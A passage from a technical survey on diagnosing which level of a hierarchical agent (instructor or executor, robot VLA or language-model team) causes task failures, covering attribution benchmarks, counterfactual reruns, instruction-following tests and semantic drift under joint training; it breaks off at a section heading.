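The point of no return is harder to find than an uncorrected error because it depends on what the agent could have done. Taken literally, it would often fall near the end of an episode, since a language model might change course as long as there is time left. But in two of the three systems that Chen and colleagues studied, the decisive steps cluster early, around the initial planning, so the annotators presumably judged what the agent was likely to do rather than everything it could have done. Like the but-for test, the definition based on corrections fails to identify a decisive error when two errors would each have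 ruined the episode.

### The 81 failures of a mobile robot

Wang and colleagues tested their robot in a simulator on 20 household tasks, each with 2 to 15 subtasks, that require it to move between work areas. The instructor is Kimi K3, a general model, and a single VLA carries out all its commands, both driving the robot and handling objects. The VLA succeeded 80 percent of the time on single skills, but the whole agent completed only 19 of 100 episodes. If every subtask had succeeded independently 80 percent of the time, the agent would have completed about 41 percent of episodes, so task length explains only part of the drop.

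For each of the 81 failures, GPT-5.6 Sol diagnosed the recording three times. Human reviewers then checked its suggestions against the video, the instructor's history and the simulator's record of where everything was. They chose one error per episode as follows:

1. List the candidate errors, such as a failed grasp, a missed placement, a bad parking position or a wrong target.
2. Look at the next three replanning attempts after each error. An attempt consists of a new decision by the instructor, an action and a new observation. If the agent completes the affected subtask within these attempts, the error counts as recovered.
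3. Check the rest of the episode for the remaining errors, and drop any that the agent corrected later.
4. Of the errors still left, choose the earliest one that kept the agent from completing the task.

If the robot fails to grasp a cup and never picks it up, the grasp is to blame, not the later attempt to put the cup down. The limit of three attempts matters less than it seems, since a correction on the tenth attempt also clears an error. But the rule doesn't account for how many attempts a recovery uses. If a robot spends most of its attempts on one grasp before succeeding, then runs out on the next subtask, the grasp isn't blamed.

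The reviewers put 17 failures (21.0 percent) down to planning, 21 (25.9 percent) to navigation and positioning, and 43 (53.1 percent) to manipulation. To test the labels, three reviewers independently classified 30 of the failed episodes, and all three agreed on 26. Fleiss' kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, was 0.86. If the other four cases were splits of two against one, any two reviewers agreed about 91 percent of the time. Random labels with the same frequencies would agree about 38 percent of the time, which gives

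$$\kappa = \frac{0.911 - 0.376}{1 - 0.376} \approx 0.86.$$

With eleven finer categories, the reviewers all agreed on 24 of 30 episodes. These figures are high, but they show only that people can apply the rule consistently. Reviewers who all used the point-of-no-return definition instead might agree just as often but assign different labels.

### What happened after the repairs

Wang and colleagues then added four repairs, one at a time, without changing the VLA. The first gave the instructor a summary of a demonstration of the task, with key images, and the second gave it a visual memory it could search. The third checked whether the robot had parked within reach of the target and moved the base if necessary. The fourth located the target in three dimensions and corrected the gripper's position.

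All runs used the same 100 starting situations, so the researchers could see which episodes each repair fixed and which it broke. The last three columns group the fixed episodes by their label before the repair.

| Repair added | Success rate (%) | Fixed | Broken | Planning | Navigation and positioning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstration | 25 | 8 | 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| Visual memory | 29 | 7 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
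| Base adjustment | 40 | 15 | 4 | 0 | 11 | 4 |
| Gripper adjustment | 47 | 10 | 3 | 0 | 1 | 9 |

Of the 40 fixes, 29 were in the category the repair was meant for. This is better evidence for the labels than agreement between reviewers, because it tests them against what the robot did next. Only the gain from base adjustment is clearly larger than chance on its own, so the evidence is not conclusive for every repair. The overall gain also appeared in new scenes, where the success rate rose from 18 to 49 percent, and on a real robot, which went from 5 to 13 successes in 20 trials.

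The remaining failures were mostly of one kind. The next table compares each episode's result before the repairs with its result after all four.

| Before the repairs | Success | Planning | Navigation and positioning | Manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success (19) | 17 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Planning (17) | 9 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Navigation and positioning (21) | 12 | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Manipulation (43) | 9 | 0 | 0 | 34 |
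| All (100) | 47 | 1 | 5 | 47 |

Manipulation failures rose from 43 to 47, even though one repair targeted them, and their share of all failures rose from 53 to 89 percent. This happened because twelve episodes that used to fail at planning or navigation now reached manipulation and failed there, not because the VLA had become worse at handling objects. A label for the earliest uncorrected error doesn't show what would have gone wrong later, so the original 53 percent understated how often manipulation would have prevented success.

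A failure at one stage also doesn't have to be fixed at that stage. Xiaomi Robotics 1, a single VLA without an instructor, completed 44 percent of the same episodes.

### A grasp that fails because the robot parked badly

Suppose the robot drives to the right counter but stops too far from a cup, and every attempt to grasp the cup fails. Wang and colleagues attribute this failure to positioning, because the robot stopped in the wrong place before it tried to grasp the cup and never corrected its position. Someone who watched only the arm would call it a manipulation failure.

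In the terms used for other agents, both labels count as executor failures, since the same VLA drives and grasps. The executor would be responsible for 64 of the 81 failures, or 79 percent. That could lead a developer to retrain the VLA, although the repair that helped most did not change the VLA.

The instructor could also be blamed. It sees the scene after each command and decides whether to go on to the grasp, so under the point-of-no-return definition it might be responsible for not ordering the robot to move closer. The experiments partly support this. Without the check on whether the target was within reach, the success rate fell from 47 to 36 percent, even though the tools for moving the base were still available. Removing those tools as well lowered it only to 35 percent. Evidently the agent could correct a bad position once it knew about it, and its main difficulty was noticing that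 the position was bad.

It would be harsh to blame an instructor for missing something it could not judge from its images. The check used a depth camera to measure the distance to the target and treated anything within 75 centimetres as reachable. "Positioning" is probably the most useful label here because it describes the problem without implying which level should have solved it.

### Automatic attribution for teams of language-model agents

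Reading logs by hand is slow, and much of the work on automating it is about teams of language-model agents. In a typical team, the instructor is an orchestrator, and the executors are agents that browse the web, read files or run code.

*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) started this line of research with Who&When, a set of failure logs from 127 multi-agent systems. People marked the responsible agent and the decisive step in each log, and the paper tested how well language models could identify them. The highest accuracy was 53.5 percent for the agent but only 14.2 percent for the exact step, and some methods did worse than random guessing.

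As in the opening example of the house, it is often unclear which level caused the failure. In one log, the final answer did not meet a condition about a five-minute walk. The orchestrator could have left the condition out, or the web-browsing agent could have ignored it. *From Flat Logs to Causal Graphs* tries to tell such cases apart by first dividing the log into subtasks and recording which steps used the results of which others. A language model then writes down what each subtask should have achieved, and the method uses these descriptions as its reference when searching backwards for steps that fell short.

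For each suspicious step, the method checks whether the input was already wrong. If the input was fine and the output was not, the blame stays with that step. Otherwise the method looks further back, and it has a special rule for loops, in which a team repeats the same failing steps:

- The planner is responsible if it keeps issuing essentially the same command despite repeated error signals.
- The executor is responsible if the planner tries sensible changes, such as different search terms, and the executor still returns bad results.

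The order of these checks matters. In the DescribeWorld episode where the instructor correctly kept asking for a pig shrine and the executor kept building iron ones, the loop rule alone would attribute the failure to the instructor's repetition. The input check prevents this, because the executor received a correct instruction and carried it out wrongly. The method also excludes any error that the team later corrected.

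When this method also received the correct answer to the task, it named the right agent in about 77 percent of the Who&When logs. It found the right step in 52.0 percent of the shorter, automatically generated logs but only 29.3 percent of the longer ones.

#### Comparing repeated runs

Ge, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Who is Introducing the Failure?*, use a different kind of evidence. They run the failed task again several times and look for actions that tend to appear when it fails. This is an adaptation of *spectrum analysis*, which programmers use to find faulty lines of code. One standard formula for how suspicious an action is, called Ochiai, is

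$$S = \frac{n_{cf}}{\sqrt{(n_{cf}+n_{uf})(n_{cf}+n_{cs})}},$$

where $n_{cf}$ is the number of failed runs that contain the action, $n_{uf}$ is the number of failed runs without it, and $n_{cs}$ is the number of successful runs that contain it.

In one example, a team had to find the volume of a fish bag in a student paper about feeding a dragon. It searched the web with a poor description, got the wrong results and never recovered. Four more runs produced two failures and two successes. If the poor search occurred in all three failures and neither success, its score is 1. An opening step that occurred in all five runs scores $3/\sqrt{3 \cdot 5} \approx 0.77$. A language model given the original log instead identified a later step as the cause, one containing the words "Error" and "file not found".

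Ge and colleagues use their own formula, which also accounts for some agents being much more active than others. It found the right action in 29.35 percent of the Who&When logs. The method uses about eight times as many tokens (units of text) per long log as the causal-graph method, and it works only if the runs differ. If a planner makes the same mistake every time and every run fails, the Ochiai formula gives that mistake the same score as every other action that always occurs. An agent like the one in DescribeWorld, which always takes its most probable action, would repeat the same episode.

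#### How often planners are responsible

Chen and colleagues built a newer benchmark, TraceElephant, from 220 failures of three systems. Unlike Who&When, it records each agent's inputs as well as its outputs. The best method that only read the logs found the responsible component 65.9 percent of the time and the exact step 30.3 percent of the time. Without the inputs and the description of the system, these figures fell to about 54 and 17 percent. Most of the tests used GPT-4o, which is long out of date, so current models may do better.

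Planners and orchestrators caused 18 to 29 percent of the failures, depending on the system. Components that dealt with websites, files or code caused roughly half. The mobile robot's 21 percent for planning falls in the same range, but this may be a coincidence because the two studies used different rules for attributing failures.

Automatic methods may also undercount planning errors. In one of the systems, Magentic-One, these methods found the step that caused the failure in 52 percent of cases when it came late in the log, but in only 8 percent when it came early. The effects of a bad plan often appear many steps later, in another agent's work.

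The human labels are uncertain too. Before the annotators discussed difficult cases, their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was 0.72 for the component and 0.64 for the step, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. Some answers counted as mistakes by an automatic method could therefore be defensible.

### Long logs and failures that leave no trace

*Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that accuracy tends to fall as logs get longer. To shorten the input, a small network trained on successful runs picks out the most unusual 20 percent of the steps, and the language model reads only those and their immediate neighbours. Across six attribution methods, this raised accuracy by an average of 11.2 percentage points for identifying the responsible agent and 7.7 points for identifying the step. The best combination found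 the right step in half of the Who&When logs, but in only 31 percent of the longer, hand-built cases. Unusual steps are not always wrong, and the network may leave out a mistake that looks like normal work.

Other failures leave no evidence in the record. Suh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Computer Use*, tested a judge that looks for the first wrong step in a computer task. One model describes what changed on the screen after each action, without knowing the task, and another uses these descriptions to identify the step. The judge agreed with human reviewers on 9 of the 10 failures visible on the screen, but on none of the 6 that were not.

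A spreadsheet program can show the correct formula but close before saving the file, for instance, or an edited picture may never reach the right folder. Suh and colleagues also use a judge that inspects the files themselves. It can detect these failures, but it looks at the final result and does not identify which step caused them. The mobile robot's reviewers had an advantage because the simulator recorded whether an object was really in the gripper. On a physical robot, they would often have had to guess from the video.

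### Repairing the named step and running the episode again

Blaming a step implies that the episode would have gone better if that step had been right. *DoVer* (2025) tests this for teams of language-model agents by changing the suspected step and rerunning the system. This requires saving the whole system's state along the way, which took considerable engineering work even in the systems chosen for the study.

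Some checks are weaker than they sound. *CausalFlow* (2026) runs the repaired version for programming and arithmetic tasks, but for web browsing a language model predicts what would have happened. That prediction could contain the same misunderstanding as the original diagnosis. Chen and colleagues rerun the system but watch only the next three steps, because many of their repaired runs would fail later for other reasons. This check raised step accuracy from 30.3 to 33.3 percent. Watching three steps can show that the agent stopped making a particular mistake, but not that the mistake caused the failure.

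The steps after the repair also matter. *When Failures Propagate* (2026), which studies agents that answer questions by searching for documents, compares keeping those steps as they were with letting the agent redo them. Keeping them shows whether the evidence already collected would have supported a correct answer, while redoing them shows whether the agent would have taken a better path. Redoing them is usually the relevant test for an instructor, because a corrected instruction changes what the executor does afterwards.

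Both tests in that study try repairs in order from the earliest step and stop at the first one that works, which can favour early steps. In the fruit example, a later correction by the instructor might also have let the executor succeed, but the search would stop before trying it.

#### Allowing for luck

Because a rerun can succeed by luck, Liao and Liang (2026), in *Repairs for Whom?*, measure how much a repair adds. Let $h_t$ be the episode up to step $t$, $a_t$ the original action and $a'$ the replacement. If $p_e$ is the probability of success when agent $e$ carries out the rest, the net gain is

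$$R_e = p_e(h_t, a') - p_e(h_t, a_t).$$

Requiring two successes in three reruns, as Li and colleagues did, does not rule out luck. Suppose the original action would have succeeded in 40 percent of reruns anyway. A completely useless repair would then pass with probability

$$3 \cdot 0.4^2 \cdot 0.6 + 0.4^3 \approx 0.35.$$

In text-based household tasks, Liao and Liang compared ways of choosing which step to replace and what to replace it with. They used failures for which at least one single-step repair had helped in earlier trials. A language model that read the log chose repairs whose success probability was 53 percentage points lower than that of repairs chosen through many reruns, partly because the log did not show the contents of closed containers. When the model had this information, the gap shrank to 19 points, but it still picked the best step to repair in only 47 percent of episodes.

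The best repair also depended on which model carried out the rest of the episode. In one failed run of a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, going to the fridge at the start helped most. For the larger Qwen2.5-14B, the same action helped most at step 20, because the model succeeded without help when it took over at the start. A third model succeeded from every point, so no repair helped it. In a wider set of failures, choosing repairs for the small model by testing them on the larger one lowered the small model's success rate by 25 percentage points.

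A log alone cannot always show which of a hierarchical agent's errors was decisive, so developers should rerun repairs with the executor they actually use and recheck the labels after retraining it.

Investigators can also leave a failure unassigned. *CARE* (2026), a paper on improving customer-service agents, describes replaying failures while changing the model, its instructions and its tools one at a time. If this does not isolate a cause, the failure keeps the label "multi-cause or unknown". This is meant to avoid training the model to work around a broken tool, which could easily happen if every failure had to be assigned a single cause.

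## Whether the executor uses the instruction, and in its ordinary sense

Running an agent on gold instructions shows which level is at fault only if three premises hold:

- the executor's actions depend on the instruction;
- the executor takes the words in their ordinary sense;
- the instructor has not learned to make up for the executor's faults.

An executor that ignores its instructions will do no better with correct ones. And if the two levels have adapted to each other, correct instructions can make a working agent fail.

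The premises are fairly safe in DescribeWorld, because the executor learns about the task only from the instructions and both levels learned their wording from the oracle. They are less safe for robots, because a VLA also sees the scene, and in some systems the whole task, so it may be able to guess what to do without the instructor.

### A plan that made no difference

Xie, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Fast Plans, Faithful Actions*, built a two-level agent from the VLA π0.5 to measure how much an executor uses its plan. The upper level writes a short list of waypoints. Each has a target position for the robot arm (the endpoint), a gripper state and the number of steps to take. The executor turns each waypoint into a movement, but it also receives the camera images and the task in words.

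The executor generates movements from random noise, so the same inputs can lead to slightly different actions. *Sensitivity* uses this randomness as a yardstick. If $q$ is the endpoint, $\delta$ a change to it, $\pi$ the executor, and $\epsilon$ and $\epsilon'$ two draws of noise, then

$$S(\delta) = \frac{\text{median}\,\lVert \pi(q+\delta;\epsilon) - \pi(q;\epsilon)\rVert}{\text{median}\,\lVert \pi(q;\epsilon') - \pi(q;\epsilon)\rVert}.$$

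All other inputs stay fixed. A sensitivity of 100 percent means that changing the endpoint alters the actions as much as drawing new noise does.

*Utility* is the drop in the completion rate $R$ when the tester erases the endpoints from the plan:

$$U = R(\text{plan}) - R(\text{plan with endpoints erased}).$$

Xie and colleagues erased an endpoint by replacing it with the arm's current position, which amounts to telling the arm to stay where it is. The table gives the results in percent for ten long tasks from LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated robot-arm tasks. Each completion rate comes from 500 episodes.

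| Executor | Sensitivity to endpoint | Completion rate, plan intact | Completion rate, endpoints erased | Utility (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.6 | 91.0 | 91.0 | 0.0 |
| Endpoint sent to every layer without limits | 348 | 15 | about 1 | 14 |
| Redesign | 42.6 | 96.2 | 88.8 | 7.4 |

The baseline responded to its other inputs. Swapping the task instruction changed its actions by 158 percent of the noise yardstick, and swapping the main camera image changed them by 281 percent. The task and the images evidently determined where it went, and the endpoint added nothing.

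If a tester had given this baseline perfect endpoints, the completion rate would have stayed at about 91 percent, because the executor barely reacts to endpoints of any kind. The subtraction rule would then assign all nine points of failure to the executor and none to the planner. The tester might conclude that the planner was already perfect, but the experiment would not have measured the quality of the planned endpoints, since the agent did just as well when the plan was to keep the arm still.

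A large gain from gold instructions, like the one in DescribeWorld, shows that the executor uses its instructions, because an executor that ignored them could not have produced it. When the gain is close to zero, the tester should also erase or scramble the instructions. If that makes no difference either, the executor is not using them.

An executor can be highly sensitive to a plan and still use it badly. In the second version in the table, Xie and colleagues sent the endpoint directly to every layer of the executor. During training, the distance from the arm's position to the endpoint almost equals the sum of the movements the executor has to predict. The executor could therefore spread that distance over the available steps without using the camera image. Its response to a changed camera image was 27 percent of the baseline's, and it ran out of time in every failed episode.

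The redesign uses the extra route only in the early, coarse stage of generating a movement. In training, it also adds noise to the endpoints and hides them 15 percent of the time, so the executor has to use the images. Xie and colleagues trained each version only once, so part of the 5.2-point gain over the baseline could be due to chance. The utility of 7.4 points is more reliable because it compares one model with itself from the same starting positions. Without endpoints, the redesigned executor still completed 88.8 percent of the tasks, so many planning errors would probably do no harm.

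### When the scene gives the task away

Many VLAs can complete tasks in familiar scenes without instructions. In *When Vision Overrides Language*, Fang, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran three VLAs on LIBERO with the instructions removed. The average success rate fell from 97.1 to 69.1 percent for OpenVLA-OFT and from 96.9 to 51.7 percent for π0.5. π0 depended much more on language and fell from 94.2 to 18.5 percent. On the group of tasks that all share one scene, none of the three exceeded 10.2 percent without instructions.

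Lian, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *LangForce*, trace this to how people collect robot data. An operator usually repeats one task in one scene, so a model that sees a cabinet can assume that the task is to open it. With $v$ for the image, $\ell$ for the instruction and $a$ for the action, they express the problem as

$$I(\ell; a \mid v) \le H(\ell \mid v).$$

The right-hand side is the uncertainty about the instruction that remains once the image is known. The left-hand side is the information the instruction and the action share beyond what the image already provides. If the image determines the instruction, both sides are zero, and the model cannot learn from the data to use the words.

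To test whether a VLA uses its instruction, Lian and colleagues trained one without any language. It succeeded in 44.6 percent of trials on 24 simulated tasks, compared with 47.8 percent for the same model with language. On the LIBERO tasks that share a scene, it succeeded in 9.8 percent of trials, compared with 97.4 percent with language. A developer who wants to know whether an executor uses the instruction therefore needs to test it in scenes that allow several tasks.

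Fang and colleagues built such a test by giving models new, feasible instructions in scenes familiar from training. π0.5 carried out the new instruction in 13.2 percent of trials and the old training task in 60.9 percent. In one part of the test, removing the object used in the old task doubled the three models' average success on the new instructions, from 20 to 40 percent. The models could evidently do some of the new tasks but acted on the familiar object instead when it was present.

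This can mislead a diagnosis in two ways. In a familiar scene, the executor may complete the task despite a wrong command, which hides the instructor's error. When the task is unusual, the executor may carry out the usual one instead, even though the instructor's command was correct. On video, the robot then competently does the wrong thing, which looks like a planning error. The same tendency could explain why extra training in the test simulator made a small VLA perform so much worse under an instructor in the Google DeepMind study.

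Part of the problem is that the executor gives the words too little weight. Fang and colleagues had the model generate an action with the instruction and another without it, and then exaggerated the difference:

$$a = a_{\text{without}} + \omega\,(a_{\text{with}} - a_{\text{without}}).$$

With a suitable $\omega$, this raised π0.5's success rate on the new instructions from 13.2 to 16.8 percent without retraining. The rate reached 21.7 percent when a separately trained model without language supplied $a_{\text{without}}$. Most of the failures remained, so underweighting explains only part of the problem.

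Language-model agents also stray from their plans. Across three benchmarks, Oota and colleagues found that agents with a general-purpose planning method followed the structure of their own declared plan in only 22 to 45 percent of runs. Programs that enforced the structure raised the completion rate on simulated household tasks from 48 to 92 percent. *From Plan to Action* (2026) reports that agents that fix software problems still showed traces of a standard sequence of phases when the plan they received left some of those phases out. An agent given a gold plan may not follow it, so its failure is weak evidence that it lacks the skills for the individual steps.

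### Executors that misread plain commands

An executor can depend heavily on an instruction without using it in its ordinary sense. *Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) describes robot policies in which the words select a familiar movement or location from training, and vision only adapts the details. For such a policy, "pick up the cup" may amount to "reach for the place where the cup usually stood". The policy would still be highly sensitive to the instruction, since different words lead to different movements, so the tester has to move the cup to discover the problem.

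Some policies also get relations backwards. In *Same Goal, Different Words* (2026), Abbas, Seraj and colleagues ran 864 simulated episodes with three world-action models, which predict future camera images as well as actions. They worded each goal in several ways. In one wording, the robot had to move a mustard bottle so that the bottle was to the right of a raisin box. In another, it had to move the bottle so that the box was to the left of the bottle, which is the same arrangement.

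Wordings of the second kind lowered the rate of correct placements by 12.2 percentage points on average. For the mustard bottle, successes fell from 20 in 24 runs to 2. When Abbas and colleagues tested one model's text encoder separately, it identified both objects but interpreted the second wording as an instruction to put the bottle on the left. This misreading is a plausible cause of the failures, but the separate test does not prove it.

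Both wordings would qualify as gold instructions, but a tester would measure the executor's failure rate on this goal as 17 percent with the first and 92 percent with the second. Averaging over goals does not solve the problem, because the second wording worked better for placing a cube behind a bowl.

The outcome check can also miss a misunderstanding. In one run, the robot was supposed to put the cube behind the bowl but moved the bowl in front of the cube. The final arrangement was correct, so the run counted as a success.

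### How training can reverse the meaning of words

These executors learned from human demonstrations and misread some of the words. Levels that train together for a shared reward can also settle on new meanings that work well between them. This is *semantic drift*, in which messages lose their ordinary meaning during training. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) explains it with a small signalling game, a type of game that the philosopher David Lewis introduced in 1969.

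The instructor sees a triangle or a square, each half the time, and sends "push red" or "push blue". The executor sees only the message and pushes a button. Red is right for the triangle and blue for the square. The reward depends on the shape and the button, not on the message.

Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor names the right button, and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor pushes the button named in the message. The pair succeeds if both levels follow the ordinary meaning or both reverse it, so the completion rate is

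$$R = \theta_I\theta_E + (1-\theta_I)(1-\theta_E).$$

Jacob and colleagues write the training objective as $J = R/2$, which changes only the speed of learning. Its gradients are

$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_I} = \theta_E - \tfrac12, \qquad \frac{\partial J}{\partial \theta_E} = \theta_I - \tfrac12.$$

Each level moves towards the ordinary meaning only if the other level follows it more than half the time. Suppose training starts with $\theta_I = 0.3$ and $\theta_E = 0.6$. The executor pulls the instructor towards the ordinary meaning at a rate of 0.1, but the instructor pushes the executor away from it at a rate of 0.2. In continuous time, adding the two equations gives

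$$\frac{d}{dt}(\theta_I + \theta_E - 1) = \theta_I + \theta_E - 1.$$

If the sum of the two probabilities starts below 1, the shortfall therefore grows exponentially, and both end at zero. If it starts above 1, both end at one. The condition for drift is

$$\theta_I^{(0)} + \theta_E^{(0)} < 1.$$

For the start at 0.3 and 0.6, the solution is

$$\theta_I(t) = \tfrac12 - 0.05e^{t} - 0.15e^{-t}, \qquad \theta_E(t) = \tfrac12 - 0.05e^{t} + 0.15e^{-t},$$

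until one of the probabilities reaches zero and the other soon follows. In this game, $\theta_I$ is also the instructor's agreement score and $\theta_E$ is the completion rate with gold instructions. The table follows all three measures during training, in percent.

| Training time | Instructor's agreement with gold | Completion rate, own instructions | Completion rate, gold instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
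| 0 | 30 | 46 | 60 |
| 0.55 | 33 | 50 | 50 |
| 1 | 31 | 53 | 42 |
| 2 | 11 | 77 | 15 |
| 2.33 | 0 | 100 | 0 |

A developer who watched only the ordinary completion rate would see steady improvement. At the end, the pair never fails, but the instructor's output never matches the gold text, and the executor fails every time it receives a gold instruction. The subtraction rule would still assign 100 points of failure to the executor and −100 to the instructor.

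The executor mostly understood the messages at first, but lost that understanding because its partner was unreliable. Jacob and colleagues prevent this by having the executor serve two instructors at once. The second instructor plays a version of the game in which blue is correct for the triangle and red for the square.

Suppose both instructors start by sending "push red" for a triangle 30 percent of the time. This is usually wrong in the original game and usually right in the reversed one, so their effects on the executor cancel at first. Meanwhile, each instructor adapts to the executor, which still follows the ordinary meaning 60 percent of the time. As the instructors improve, they push the executor towards the ordinary meaning too. Jacob and colleagues prove that this always happens if the instructors start alike and $\theta_E$ starts above one half. The proof applies to very simple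 agents with one adjustable number each, which cannot, for example, send the same message for every shape.

### Swapping instructors in the strategy game

Jacob and colleagues then looked for drift in MiniRTS. They took an instructor and an executor that imitated human players, then trained the two together with a reward only for winning. To see whether the executor still followed instructions in their ordinary sense, they paired it with the original instructor, which had learned its wording from people and had not gone through the joint training.

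Each win rate in the table is in percent and comes from 2,000 games against rule-based opponents. The multitask executor trained on three versions of the game with different unit strengths, and each version had its own instructor.

| Executor's training | With its own instructor | With the imitation instructor |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 30.3 | 30.3 |
| Joint training | 65.7 | 48.4 |
| Joint training, three times as long | 86.9 | 59.2 |
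| Multitask training | 76.5 | 60.7 |
| Multitask training, three times as long | 90.6 | 67.2 |

After joint training, replacing the instructor with the imitation instructor lowered the win rate from 65.7 to 48.4 percent. Some of this 17.3-point drop may come from drift, meaning that the executor no longer interpreted the words as people had meant them. But the imitation instructor had never trained to win, so it probably also chose worse strategies, which would lower the win rate even if the executor understood every instruction.

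Pairing the jointly trained instructor with the original executor would help to separate the two causes. If that pair won many more games than the original pair, the new instructor would have to be giving better orders in words that the old executor still interpreted correctly. A low win rate would be more ambiguous, because the old executor might interpret good orders correctly but lack the skill to carry them out.

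The executor kept at least some of the ordinary meanings after joint training. With the same imitation instructor, it won 30.3 percent of games before joint training and 48.4 percent after. The multitask executor also relied on its instructor. In another version of the game, it won 88.3 percent of games with an instructor trained for that version but only 33.2 percent with a random one.

Jacob and colleagues tested for drift more directly by ordering the executors to produce a particular unit and recording which unit they produced. They added up the probabilities of a wrong unit over all unit types and got 2.98 after joint training and 1.98 after multitask training, where zero would mean no mistakes. Some of these mistakes may date from before the joint training, since imitation had not made the executor perfect.

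The meaning of "swordman" shifted more than most, towards "spearman". Spearmen are slightly stronger overall under the original rules, so an executor that misread the word won more often. Multitask training reduces the advantage of this misreading, because a unit that is strong in one version of the game may be weak in another.

How much multitask training helps is less clear than the win rates suggest, because an executor trained on three versions of the game played as many games on each version as a single-version executor did on one, and so three times as many in total. The fairer comparison is with the single-version executor that trained three times as long. With the imitation instructor, that executor won 59.2 percent of games and the multitask executor won 60.7 percent, a difference that could easily be chance. In three other versions of the game, with instructors trained on those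 versions, the multitask executor was ahead by 2.4 to 4.2 percentage points.

### Which training methods allow drift

Drift also occurs outside small game-playing models. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, study the reasoning that a language model writes before its answer. They measure drift by how poorly the model predicts human language, using an average KL divergence (a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions). They prove that the model can drift without limit if training rewards only correct final answers. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the model imitates example texts, sets a limit on drift. In one example, a trained model confused the price of a dog with the price of grooming it.

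The theorem is about one model, but an instructor is in a similar position if it is rewarded only for the task's outcome. Sullivan and Koller also found that separate training runs that started from the same model and used the same data developed different linguistic habits. So an instructor and an executor from separate runs might misunderstand each other even if each works well with the partner from its own run.

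The simplest protection is to keep the executor fixed while the instructor learns. *Towards Developmentally Plausible Rewards* (2025), which trains a speaker model with a fluent listener, notes that a fixed listener largely prevents drift because it ties messages to the original data. But the speaker can still learn to exploit oddities in how the listener responds.

### Instructors that make up for the executor's faults

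An instructor can adapt to its executor while using every word in its ordinary sense. *Hierarchical reinforcement learning with natural language subgoals* (Ahuja, Kopparapu and colleagues, 2023) describes an agent trained to find an apple behind a gate in a three-dimensional environment. The agent opens the gate by placing an object of the right colour on a sensor. The executor learned to follow instructions from human players and then stayed fixed. The instructor learned from both human instructions and the reward, and could issue a new command every eight time steps. Because the executor could not change, the two levels could not invent a private language.

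The instructor gave the instruction "Drop it" much more often on the hard levels, which contain several wrong objects, than on the easy ones. Ahuja and colleagues suggest that it may have been correcting the executor for picking up the wrong object. It could also have been correcting its own mistake, because the agent can't see the sensor's colour from the starting position on these levels, and the instructor may have named the wrong object before the colour was visible. Checking the log for whether the executor was holding the object named in the previous instruction could distinguish these explanations.

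If the instructor was compensating for the executor's mistakes, both standard measures would be unfair to the instructor. A gold plan written in advance might be to check the colour, pick up the matching object and put it on the sensor. That plan does not include "drop it", so giving that instruction would lower the instructor's agreement score just when it prevented a failure. In a run on the gold plan, the executor would not receive the instruction to let go of the wrong object, and the agent could do worse than with its own instructor.

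The real robot arm that accepts several styles of command provides clearer evidence of compensation. Chen and colleagues used the VLM Gemini 3.0 as the arm's instructor and at first allowed it to name only subtasks. In one episode, Gemini correctly ordered the robot four times to grasp a screw, but the executor did not recognize the screw and picked up a corn cob twice and a mushroom twice. Gemini detected the mistake every time but could only order the robot to release the object and try again.

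When the instructor could also point to positions in the image or command simple motions, it often worked around such faults. For example, if the robot reached for a vegetable instead of a hammer, the instructor could direct the gripper up and to the right. Average progress on the tasks rose from 64 to 84 percent, and progress on putting the screw on a plate rose from 30 to 80 percent.

Most people would write "Grasp the screw" as the gold instruction. If a tester replaced the instructor's more flexible commands with correct subtask commands like this one, progress would probably fall back towards 64 percent. The instructor would then get a negative error share of about 20 points, because its commands had been masking a weakness in the executor.

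Some developers train both levels to adapt to each other. In *Online Self-Training for Co-Adaptation in Hierarchical Diffusion Policies*, Grislain, Kappel and colleagues (2026) use an upper level that generates images of intermediate goals for a robot arm. They repeatedly run the agent, keep the successful episodes and retrain both levels on them. The upper level learns to generate goals that the executor has reached before, and the executor learns to follow that upper level's plans. The executor might then find a gold plan from a human demonstration harder to follow than the agent's own. A lower completion rate with the gold plan would reflect how closely the levels had adapted to each other, rather than an error in the human plan.

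But an instructor can compensate only if the executor responds well to some other command. Chen and colleagues' instructor could work around the executor's failure to recognize a screw because the arm could already move left and close its gripper on command. *InfCoiL* (2026) covers a planner and a controller that move objects with a simulated human body. Retraining only the planner raised the success rate from 56.09 to 56.98 percent, while retraining only the controller raised it to 73.37 percent. The planner apparently had few other commands that worked well, since the fixed controller limited which plans the body could carry out.

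## From error shares to claims about competence

An error share records where an agent lost points. It is tempting to conclude more from it, namely that the executor already has the skills a task needs and only lacks good instructions. For DescribeWorld, the argument has three premises:

1. With gold instructions, the executor completes nearly every task.
2. An executor that does this has the skills those tasks require.
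3. It still has those skills in an ordinary run.

If all three are true, failures in ordinary runs come mainly from the levels above the executor.

The first premise is a measurement, a rate of 97.2 percent on the random selection of unseen tasks. The second is less certain, partly because the oracle also times its instructions and repeats them after mistakes, and partly because the premise depends on how widely a skill is supposed to apply. The third can fail if the instructor leads the agent into situations the oracle would have avoided.

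### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky distinguished *competence*, what a speaker knows of a language, from *performance*, how the speaker uses that knowledge on a particular occasion. Someone who knows English well can still lose track of a long sentence. In 2020, the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied the distinction to comparisons between people and machines. A machine may fail a test because of the test conditions, so a fair comparison puts people and machines under similar constraints.

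Here, an executor is competent at a skill if it would act correctly across all the instructions and states the skill covers, given enough time and no leftover errors from earlier steps. Its performance is what it does in an actual episode.

Building in DescribeWorld shows why the range matters. Every house starts with the action "use-3", and the action for diamond is always "use-5", so a diamond house takes use-3 and then use-5. An executor that has practised gold houses and diamond shrines, but not diamond houses, could work this out if it had learned one rule for the structure and another for the material. An executor that had memorized each pair of actions would do just as well on everything it had practised but could not build a diamond house, so only tests on unfamiliar combinations can distinguish the two.

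### Four kinds of unfamiliar task

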